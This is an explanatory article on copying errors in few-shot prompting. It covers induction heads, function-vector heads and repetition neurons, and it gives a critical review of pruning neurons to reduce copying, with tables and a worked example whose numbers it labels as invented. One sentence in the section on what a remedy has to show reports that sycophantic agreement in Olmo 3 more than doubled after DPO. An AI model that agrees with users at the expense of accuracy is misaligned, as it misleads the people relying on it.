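# Copying errors in language models: when to fix the training data and when to edit the model

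## What a copying error is, and the ways to correct a model

A large language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. It makes a copying error when it gets the task wrong by repeating one of the example answers. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →". The numbers count vowels, so the right answer is 3. Answering 2 or 5 would be a copying error, while 4 would be an ordinary mistake because it isn't one of the example answers.

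Developers can try to correct such errors by changing the training data or by directly changing some of the trained model's weights.

### The parts of a model and the stages of its training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its predictions depend on the prompt and on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Each worked example is called a shot, so the vowel prompt above is 2-shot.

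Most current models are transformers: stacks of layers with two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. When the model is about to continue "Octopus →", a head can fetch the earlier "2" or "5". (Some heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it.) The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer between the two matrices. If h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the neurons' activations, and w₁, w₂, w₃ the matching columns of the second matrix, the block's output is

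h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

with one term for each neuron. A mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward layers into many such blocks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on prompts paired with the desired answers. Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Its common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents such a sequence for an open family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and two shorter stages added 50 to 100 billion tokens each. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers followed.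 The 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs, with roughly 47 days for the base model and 9 for everything after it, so the compute a data remedy needs depends a good deal on which stage has to be rerun.

Data curation can happen at any of these stages. It covers choosing, filtering, rewriting or masking the text that the model trains on.

A weight edit overwrites selected weights in the finished model, without further training. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, tried four versions: setting a neuron's output column to zero, shrinking it, amplifying it, and flipping its sign. The first is called pruning, and it can also target single weights, attention heads or experts. In the sum above, pruning neuron 2 removes the term h₂w₂ and leaves the other terms unchanged. Ali and colleagues prune neurons that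 score high for copying under Integrated Gradients, a method that sums gradients as a component increases from zero to its actual value.

People often loosely call pruning an "architectural" intervention, to contrast it with work on the data. In the stricter usage of *ModHiFi* (2025), unstructured pruning scatters zeros through the weight matrices without changing the architecture, while structured pruning can make a model smaller and faster. *ROSE* (2026) makes the same distinction, with structured pruning removing channels, attention heads and whole layers. Zeroing a neuron falls somewhere between the two. It affects a complete unit, but the network keeps the same layers, widths and connections unless someone removes the empty rows and columns from the matrices.

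### The definition and its neighbours

Ali and colleagues call a prediction a copying prediction if it is wrong and matches the answer to one of the examples in the prompt. In the vowel prompt, the example answers are 2 and 5, so a wrong prediction of either number is a copying prediction.

A copied answer is a copying error only if it is wrong. A model that looks up a departure time in a pasted timetable has to copy, and even in a few-shot prompt the right answer may be one that an example already used. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on fact questions such as where a person was born. With four examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model repeated an example answer in 50.2% of its predictions, but doing so would have been correct in only 24.7% of cases. Even if the model got all of those cases right, at least 25.5% of its predictions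 were copying errors.

A repetition loop comes from a different source, the model's own earlier output. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes how, once a loop has begun, that output reinforces the repetition, often for dozens or hundreds of tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues built a detector that looks for a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row at the end of the output, or for four consecutive lines with the same content. Such a detector would miss a copying error, which can last only one token.

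Recitation draws on text that the model saw in training and stored in its weights. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which feeds the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50. A match alone is weak evidence of recitation, because some text is predictable enough for a model to produce without having seen it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore calibrates the test on comparable text from outside the training data. Copying errors need the same precaution, because a wrong answer can match an example for reasons unrelated to that example.

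### Two labels, or one

The problem is worst in sentiment classification. If a prompt contains one positive and one negative review, S contains both labels, so any wrong label is in S. Copying errors then make up 100% of the errors for every model that outputs only those two labels, including one that picks between them at random.

Ali and colleagues encountered this case when they tested Llama 2 7B on SST-2, a two-label sentiment dataset, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Pruning raised accuracy from 88.1% to 89.8% at two shots and from 92.0% to 92.2% at four. They took the gain as a sign that pruning acts on copying rather than on a bias in the dataset. But the gain is small, and when both labels are in S, the error counts can't distinguish a copied label from a misjudged review.

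Changing the examples and seeing how the predictions change is more informative here. Zhao and colleagues varied the number and order of the labels in sentiment prompts and found that GPT-3 tended to predict the label that appeared more often and the one nearest the end. They also replaced the review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive example, the model gave this input a 61.8% probability of being positive. Because "N/A" has no right answer, this test doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as an error.

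The opposite extreme is a prompt in which all the examples carry the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on prompts with eight animal descriptions, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" examples to zero with eight. The examples clearly caused these answers, but it is less clear that the answers are mistakes, because the rule "always say cat" fits all eight examples. Liu grants that uniform labels are strong evidence for such a rule if in-context learning is treated as inference about the task. In the definition, "wrong" therefore means wrong by the rule the experimenter had in mind.

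Liu also labelled the examples with a mixture of five nonsense words, so no single label dominated the prompt. Four models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the sensible answer. A model that does this will produce many errors that belong to S without favouring any one example.

### How often would a wrong guess match by chance?

In vowel counting, more of the possible wrong answers are outside S. Ali and colleagues chose words with 1 to 8 vowels, gave the examples in each prompt different counts, and kept the right answer out of S. Seven of the eight possible counts are therefore wrong, and n of those seven appear in an n-shot prompt. A model that picks uniformly among the wrong answers will match an example's answer with probability n/7.

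Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) made a similar correction for prompts with false labels in *Overthinking the Truth*. They divided the rate at which a model chose the misleading label by the rate expected from a random classifier, which is one over the number of labels. The table below shows the n/7 baseline above the ratios of copying errors to all errors that Ali and colleagues measured. This assumes that the rules Ali and colleagues describe for their 2-shot prompts also apply to the other columns.

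| Errors that match an example | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform wrong guesses (n/7) | 14.3% | 28.6% | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| OPT 125M | 80.2% | 65.7% | 68.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-2 Small | 93.6% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| OPT 350M | 22.7% | 77.5% | 81.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 85.3% | 43.0% | 71.1% | 81.2% |
| Bloom 560M | 75.1% | 39.0% | 58.0% | 68.6% |
| Bloom 1.1B | 98.7% | 68.0% | 77.7% | 90.6% |
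| OPT 1.3B | 95.1% | 37.8% | 68.2% | 80.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2% | 43.9% | 62.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.5% | 50.0% | 69.1% | 79.2% |
| Mean of the nine models | 80.9% | 53.5% | 69.2% | 77.7% |

All 36 measured ratios are above the baseline, though they come from a single run. The gap is very large with one example. It shrinks with two, and OPT 1.3B and Bloom 560M are only about ten points above the baseline. From two examples to four, the mean ratio rises 24 points but the baseline rises 29, so these figures are not evidence that more examples increase copying.

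One can go a step further and ask what share of the errors would have to be real copies. Call that share f, and suppose that the remaining errors are uniform guesses. The measured ratio r is then f + (1 − f) × n/7, which gives

f = (r − n/7) / (1 − n/7).

For Llama 3 8B, f is about 0.81 at one shot, 0.30 at two, 0.46 at three and 0.51 at four, so the "half of all errors" at two shots falls to less than a third.

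Real wrong answers are not uniform, though. Few English words have seven or eight vowels, and a model that miscounts will probably land near the true number. If the example words cluster on the same small counts, wrong answers will match them by chance much more often. Suppose all the words and guesses stay between 1 and 5. Four wrong answers are then possible, two examples cover half of them, and the chance rate at two shots is 50%. Llama 3 8B matches at exactly that rate, and four of the other models fall below it. The assumption is too strict, since it implies that every wrong answer would be a match at four shots, and no model reaches 100%. Errors that are not numbers would also lower the chance rate. Still, the 2-shot column alone is weak evidence of copying for about half the models.

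In the 1-shot column, eight of the nine models still have rates far above chance, even if chance is 25%. But one example doesn't determine the task. After "Dolphin → 2", the number could be the count of vowels or syllables, or it could always be 2, so some of these models may have had no rule to apply. Ali and colleagues note that failing to recognise the pattern can produce the same errors.

Ali and colleagues also say that copying occurs at a similar rate in other tasks, but their figures do not quite support this. When Llama 3 8B counted the objects mentioned in a sentence, copying errors made up 10% of its errors with one example in the prompt and 24% with four. The models are also old and small. They first posted the work in October 2024, and no model in the table has more than 8 billion parameters.

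### A test that separates copying from applying the rule

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, get around the coincidence problem by designing prompts in which copying and rule-following lead to different, known answers. A prompt defines endings for invented words: say, "-or" for big, "-nak" for many and "-um" for one. It shows "big one zud = zud-or-um" and asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". Carrying over the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Every prompt draws new words and endings, so nothing learned in training helps. The score compares the probabilities of the two candidates:

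P(copy) = p(copied) / (p(copied) + p(correct)),

with 0.5 as the point of indifference.

Of 17 models, six scored 0.70 or more, eight scored 0.30 or less, and three fell in between. Size does not explain the split, since Pythia 12B, from an older family, scored 0.80 and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B scored 0.09. Deleting the closest example weakened the preference for the copied candidate, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect. This shows that the preference depends on the example, which counting errors could not show.

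This test is also limited, because P(copy) measures which of two answers the model is more likely to give, not how often it gives either one. Pythia 410M had the highest P(copy), 0.91, but when it wrote freely it produced the copied form on only 13% of prompts and stopped after one ending on 56%. Ali and colleagues would not count "wug-or-um" as a copying error, because that exact answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

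Other papers measure copying differently. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports a "copy rate", the share of predictions, right or wrong, that match the most recent example's label. In *Z-ICL* (2022), the "copying effect" is a bias towards the labels of examples that closely resemble the test input. Percentages from different papers should therefore not be compared.

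### What a remedy has to show

A fall in copying errors helps the user only if accuracy also rises. For example, a model might make 60 errors on 100 prompts, 40 of them copying errors. If it still makes 60 errors after treatment but only 20 are copying errors, the user has gained nothing, because other wrong answers have replaced the copied ones. The ratio of copying errors to all errors can also make an improvement look like a failure, because it rises if the treatment removes other errors faster than copying errors.

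The improvement also has to appear on held-out prompts, which played no part in choosing or training the remedy, and preferably on different tasks. For weight edits, Lazaridis and colleagues froze their chosen edits before trying them on new prompts, and compared each with random edits of the same size in the same layers. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake the lucky effect of disturbing the network for a precise repair. *SCAN* (2026) lists similar criteria used by researchers who edit facts into models: the edit should work on the original question, carry over to rewordings, leave unrelated answers unchanged, and preserve general ability.

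Retrieval should be tested separately, because copying from the prompt is usually what the user wants. A model that has stopped repeating example answers but can no longer quote a contract correctly is worse than before. The standard tests hide a sentence or a set of values in a long text and ask the model for them. Ali and colleagues ran such tests on their pruned models.

Lastly, the remedy must not introduce a new fault, and retraining can do so just as weight edits can. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after the DPO stage. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the increase remained after the reinforcement learning that followed.

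## How language models copy from their context

Copying begins in the attention heads. The best-understood mechanism is the induction circuit, a pair of heads in different layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) explains how it works in small transformers.

### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose a text contains the tokens "red fox blue jay red" and the model has to predict the next one. The copying circuit makes "fox" more likely, because "fox" came after "red" the last time "red" appeared.

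The process starts in an earlier layer, with a previous-token head. At every position, this head copies in information about the token just before, so each token ends up carrying a mark of its predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | fox | blue | jay | red |
| Mark | none | after "red" | after "fox" | after "blue" | after "jay" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 5 it forms a query vector q from the current token, "red", and compares it with a key vector kⱼ from each position j. Leaving out a scaling constant, position j receives this share of the head's attention:

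aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

The keys contain the marks, so the query best matches the key at position 2, which gets most of the attention. The head then copies the token at that position, not the mark, and its output makes "fox" more probable as the next token.

The circuit doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on random tokens, and researchers use random sequences to detect induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) repeated a string of 50 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the tokens that had followed the current token in earlier repeats. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B scored at least 0.3 out of 1, some as high as 0.98.

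The circuit needs two layers because the marks must be in place before the induction head can match them. Olsson and colleagues tested this by altering one-layer models so that each key also included part of the previous token's key, which supplies the mark without a second head. The altered models gained much more from a longer context than ordinary one-layer models, which gain little.

The same steps lead to a copying error on the vowel prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →". The current token is the arrow, and both "2" and "5" carry the mark "after →". An induction head that matches only exact tokens would split its attention between them and promote two wrong answers.

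The same behaviour can help when the right answer is among the examples. Crosbie and Shutova examined a word-pair task in which the strongest induction head in Llama-3-8B attended from the final colon mainly to the example labels, especially the correct label for the new pair.

### From induction heads to function vectors

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. Later experiments have narrowed that claim considerably, but it is why so much research on copying starts with these heads.

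Olsson and colleagues gathered their evidence by following 34 models through training. Induction heads appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and at the same time the models became much better at using context. The researchers measured this by how much lower the prediction error was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, a difference that grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this benefit. The researchers had no such ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they described the evidence there as mainly correlational.

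Exact copying could not explain most in-context learning, so the proposal also relied on looser matching. In a synthetic text made of short labelled lines, one induction head in the largest model attended from "January bird" mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". "April fish" fits the same template of a month followed by an animal. On similar problems, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions.

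Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the average. The score is the resulting gain for the right answer:

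score = p(right answer, with the replacement) − p(right answer, without it)

In a translation experiment, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one. Llama 2 7B then tended to translate the German word into English. When they instead inserted the outputs of concept heads, which copy the meaning of whole words, the model still answered in Russian but gave a different word.

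Yin and Steinhardt removed both kinds of head from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more, and the gap was wider in larger models. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

The strongest function-vector heads also tended to rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

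On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads instead mattered more in all but the smallest models. Much of the apparent contradiction thus comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both better prediction late in a text and accuracy on a task shown by examples.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head.

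### How far the findings conflict

Crosbie and Shutova had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In one of their tasks, a model had to label four-letter sequences as repeating ("X H X H") or random, using the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar". With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was 91.3% accurate. Removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores, about ten heads, lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%. The 31.6-point drop was the largest from removing 1% of heads, and removing 3% lowered accuracy by up to 39.8 points. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell less on this task, from 88.1% to 73.4% with 1% removed.

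The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing the 1% of its heads with the highest induction scores erased 63.8% of the benefit of having examples in the prompt, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

Both studies measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain this disagreement. But Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads even when those heads also had high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt did the same, they too found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads.

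The tasks probably matter as well. A model can give an antonym using knowledge stored in its weights once the examples have identified the task. But nothing in the weights links "X H X H" to "Foo", so the model has to get that link from the prompt.

Crosbie and Shutova's best evidence for induction itself comes from leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking this pattern in 1% of the heads reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the repeating-letters task to 65.3%, causing most of the drop seen when the heads were removed. However, in the letter tasks the blocked tokens were labels, colons and line breaks. A head that encodes the task presumably has to attend to the labels too, so this experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

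The results are therefore mostly compatible. Models seem able to do many word tasks without the heads that do little besides induction, at least in the range of 1 to 7 billion parameters that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Abstract patterns depend heavily on heads with high induction scores, some of which may also encode the task. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a training method, HAPAX, that reduced accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens by 66% while still allowing abstract in-context learning to emerge.

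The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how developers build a model. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. One gained depth during training by duplicating layers, and another ran the same block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than a conventional model did, for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens. Function-vector heads remained important, however.

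*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that recognise which labels are possible from heads that move the model towards the right one. It places induction heads in the first group. If that is right, a copying error could arise when the first group works and the second fails, because the model would then pick a wrong label from the examples.

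### Repetition neurons

Feed-forward neurons take part in copying too. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, studied "repetition neurons", which become more active when a model starts repeating itself. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts generated by the model and marked where the repetition began. For each neuron, they subtracted its average activation over the 30 tokens before that point from its average over the 30 tokens after it. The neurons with the largest differences were the repetition neurons. (This differs from the search for copying neurons by Ali and colleagues, which starts from wrong answers.)

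Doan and colleagues set 250 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons to zero at a time, choosing repetition neurons from the first, middle or last fifth of the layers. They then tested the model on five tasks adapted from Crosbie and Shutova's. The table shows the change in the model's accuracy on pattern examples, in percentage points, with ten examples in the prompt. The last column shows the effect of removing the top 3% of induction heads.

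| Task | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | −0.7 | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | −0.6 | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | +0.5 | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| Word pairs, set 1 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| Word pairs, set 2 | −1.7 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

These figures overstate the loss of ability because they cover only the examples that contain a pattern. Without its induction heads, the model was 3 to 38 points more accurate on the random examples, which suggests that it had partly shifted towards answering "no pattern". Averaged over the two equally common classes, accuracy fell by about 19 to 31 points.

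Removing neurons from the late layers cut repetition in generated text by up to 40%, but it also damaged other abilities. In Czech-to-English translation without examples, the model lost 12 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Removing neurons from the middle layers also reduced repetition, but lowered BLEU by only 0.8 points. Doan and colleagues therefore recommend intervening in the middle layers to reduce repetition.

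They also suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the late neurons, which enforce it. Removing both groups lowered recall on pattern examples by more than 90% in three of the five tasks. This was a larger drop than removing the heads alone caused, which suggests that the neurons also receive the signal by other routes. If they received it only from those heads, removing the neurons as well would have had no further effect.

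### Copying at the wrong time

Induction heads can produce both useful and harmful copies. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

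Removing the copying mechanism altogether would be a poor remedy for copying errors. Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 heads in Llama 2 7B that copy individual tokens, then asked the model to reproduce a sentence. It kept the general meaning but dropped a phrase and changed the word order. After the same kind of change, Llama 3 8B was asked to copy a Python loop and rewrote it as a one-line expression. The altered Llama 2 could still translate words, so a translation test would not have revealed the problem.

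In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) had Llama and Qwen models reproduce ordered lists of 14 letters. Removing induction heads harmed recall more than removing random heads. In a separate test, the models read a long random list with one repeated word. Removing random heads often made them more likely to continue with the word that had followed the repeated word's first occurrence. Some heads may therefore suppress copying, and pruning them could make copying errors more common.

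Removing heads more selectively can help. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes heads that make models susceptible to corrupted examples. Removing ten such heads, identified on one rule-learning task, improved performance on another task with corrupted examples by an average of 3.80%.

But the same heads can be harmful in one task and useful in another. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) looked for heads that suppress the right answer in three small Pythia models. Removing them raised accuracy on two rule-learning tasks by 2.4 to 6.8 points, from baselines only slightly above chance. In the 410-million-parameter model, one group of these heads supported correct answers when the task was to give antonyms.

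A permanent weight edit applies to every prompt, including those where the model should copy. Removing components can correct copying errors without harming correct copying only if those components act mostly when copying is wrong, or if other parts of the model can take over their useful functions.

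## Pruning the neurons behind copying errors

Ali and colleagues looked for such components among the feed-forward neurons. They guessed that a small set of neurons makes a model repeat example answers in many tasks, and that without those neurons the model would follow the rule more often. If they were right, a developer could find the neurons on one artificial task, delete them once, and improve few-shot accuracy on tasks not used in the search.

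### Scoring and removing the neurons

The artificial task was vowel counting. Ali and colleagues generated 400 prompts with two examples each, and used 300 to score neurons and 100 for validation. They scored neurons only on prompts where the model made a copying error.

The score starts from the gap between the probability of an example answer and the probability of the true answer. Let w be the neuron's value, ŵ its normal value in the model, and α a dial that runs from 0 (the neuron is off) to 1 (the neuron is unchanged). For an example answer yᵢ and the true answer t, the gap is

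Δᵢ(α) = P(yᵢ | w = αŵ) − P(t | w = αŵ).

Ali and colleagues call the overall difference between the example answers and the true answer the prediction shift. Integrated Gradients turns the dial from 0 to 1 and adds up the gradient of the gap along the way:

IG = Σᵢ ŵ ∫₀¹ (∂|Δᵢ(α)| / ∂w) dα

In practice they replace the integral with a sum over 20 evenly spaced steps:

IG ≈ Σᵢ (ŵ / 20) × Σᵣ ∂|Δᵢ(r/20)| / ∂w, for r = 1 to 20.

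This looks more complicated than it is. Only one neuron changes, and adding up a rate of change gives the total change, so the exact integral equals

IG = Σᵢ ( |Δᵢ(1)| − |Δᵢ(0)| ).

In other words, the score is how much larger the gaps are when the neuron is on than when it is off.

Each neuron now has one score per prompt. Ali and colleagues rescale these so that the neuron's lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then take the average over the set of prompts D:

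R = (1/|D|) Σₖ (IGₖ − IGₘᵢₙ) / (IGₘₐₓ − IGₘᵢₙ)

Finally, they search for the best set of neurons to prune. Pruning a neuron means setting the weights that feed it to zero, so that it no longer responds to the prompt. They prune the 1% of neurons with the highest R in one block, then the top 2%, and so on up to 10%, and repeat this separately for every block. They test each version on the 100 validation prompts and keep the one that counts vowels most accurately. OPT-1.3B has 24 blocks, so the search covers 240 versions. The best one lacked 7% of the neurons in block 14, or about 0.3% of all the neurons in the model.

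### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the model wrongly answers 2 to the earlier prompt "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →". The table gives made-up probabilities for the intact model and for three versions that each lack one neuron. The score is the sum of the absolute gaps in the intact model minus the sum without the neuron. The last column repeats the calculation without absolute values.

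| Model | P(2) | P(5) | P(3), correct | Sum of absolute gaps | Score | Score with signs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | | |
| Without neuron A | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.01 + 0.23 = 0.24 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Without neuron B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Without neuron C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.00 = 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 |

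Neuron A promotes the copied answer and correctly gets a positive score. Neuron B promotes it far more strongly, and removing B would correct the error, but B gets a negative score. Neuron C helps the model reach the right answer, yet gets the highest score of the three.

The absolute value causes both mistakes. B is an extreme case, since one neuron seldom changes the probabilities this much. C's problem is more ordinary. Whenever the copied answer is more likely than the true one and the other example answer is less likely, the two gaps add up to

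(P(2) − P(3)) + (P(3) − P(5)) = P(2) − P(5).

On such prompts, the score leaves out the true answer and measures how far a neuron favours one example answer over the other. The score works as intended when both example answers are more likely than the true one.

The code may differ from the printed formula. Ali and colleagues define the prediction shift itself without an absolute value, and in the 2024 version they describe attributing the summed probability of the example answers, which would not have this problem.

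The rescaling can also give a higher R to a neuron with smaller effects. Suppose neuron D scores 0.001, 0.008 and 0.009 on three prompts, and neuron E scores 0.010, 0.020 and 0.090. E has the larger effect on every prompt, but D's average lies higher within its own range, so D gets R = 0.625 and E gets R = 0.375. R measures how consistently a neuron scores near its own maximum, rather than how much the neuron matters.

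Even so, the rescaling helped. When OPT-350M had to change letters to uppercase after one example, its accuracy was 51% with the full method and 37% without the rescaling. A flawed score may still work because the validation step picks the most accurate of many candidate edits, so only one of them has to be useful.

### What improved

Ali and colleagues tested the pruned models on 18 tasks. Seven were algorithmic, such as changing a letter's case or picking the last item in a list. Five were linguistic, such as forming plurals, and six required facts, such as a country's capital.

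With two examples, pruning raised OPT-1.3B's accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points across all 18 tasks, but the median gain was only 3.5. The most striking gain was in changing letters to lowercase, where accuracy rose from 24% to 83%. The average gain was 14.0 points on the algorithmic tasks, 9.4 on the linguistic ones and 1.2 on the factual ones. For OPT-2.7B, the three averages were 7.1, 7.2 and 1.8. Losses were rare, and in the eight transformer models with published scores, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points on any task.

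Pruning can't supply a country's capital that the model hasn't learned, so it makes sense that the factual tasks gained least. Yang and colleagues found a similar limit with SmolLM2-360M on their invented-word task. They selected ten attention heads that favoured the copied ending and, while training the model further, penalised those heads for attending to that ending. The heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model still favoured the copied ending and never wrote the right answer.

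Ali and colleagues also found gains on longer answers. ICLEval is a benchmark that tests exact copying and rule learning, and some of its answers are several tokens long. Llama 3 8B improved by 2 or 3 points in five of the six categories and stayed at 94% in the sixth. The older Llama 7B improved in all six, by 2 to 8 points. The exact-copying categories improved too, which is odd because the pruned neurons supposedly drive copying. Llama 7B went from 87% to 91% on unstructured text and from 33% to 38% on structured text.

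On object counting, copying errors made up a smaller share of Llama 3 8B's mistakes after pruning:

| Share of errors that are copying errors | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 10% | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| After pruning | 4% | 10% | 12% | 15% |

These relative reductions are large, but copying errors are a small share of all errors. If the number of other errors stayed the same, total errors fell by about 6% with one example and 11% with four. Accuracy rose, and the pruned model beat two methods that don't change the model itself. One of them gives the examples different weights, and the other searches for better instructions.

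To check that the choice of neurons mattered, Ali and colleagues also pruned the same percentage of neurons at random in three small models, on two tasks with one to four examples. Pruning the chosen neurons gave higher accuracy than random pruning in 21 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other three, where accuracy was already at least 96%. This is good evidence that choosing neurons by their score matters. But random pruning sometimes helped too. It raised GPT-2 Small's one-shot accuracy on uppercase letters from 24% to 34%, about a third of the gain from targeted pruning, which reached 53%. A single random draw can do well by chance, so many draws from the same block would have been a stronger control.

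### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

The benefit of pruning shrinks as the prompt includes more examples. Ali and colleagues gave Bloom 560M and OPT 350M up to 64 examples on the linguistic tasks. Pruning still helped at the upper end, but by less, and for Bloom most of the gain came with fewer than about 20 examples. A user who has more examples can add them to the prompt instead.

Adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt can also provide much of the improvement that pruning does. The table shows average accuracy on four linguistic tasks, with and without a description such as "Convert verbs from present to gerund form".

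| Model | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16% | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| with a task description | 19% | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| pruned | 25% | 44% | 44% | 47% |
| pruned, with a description | 27% | 45% | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 85% | 88% | 89% |
| with a task description | 70% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| pruned | 73% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| pruned, with a description | 73% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

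For GPT-2 Small, pruning is clearly better than a description. For Llama 3 8B, the two methods score within a point of each other with two or more examples and tie with four, partly because the model has less room to improve. Still, someone deciding whether to edit a model of this size should try a one-line instruction first.

Pruning helped an instruction-tuned version of OPT-1.3B about as much as it helped the base model. It also beat fine-tuning on the vowel task in three small models.

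### What pruning cost

Ali and colleagues tested whether a pruned model could still look things up in its prompt, using the retrieval tasks of RULER, a long-context benchmark, with prompts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Pruning reduced Llama-3.1-Instruct's retrieval scores only slightly, from 98.4% to 98.2% on average and from 92.6% to 92.1% at the longest length.

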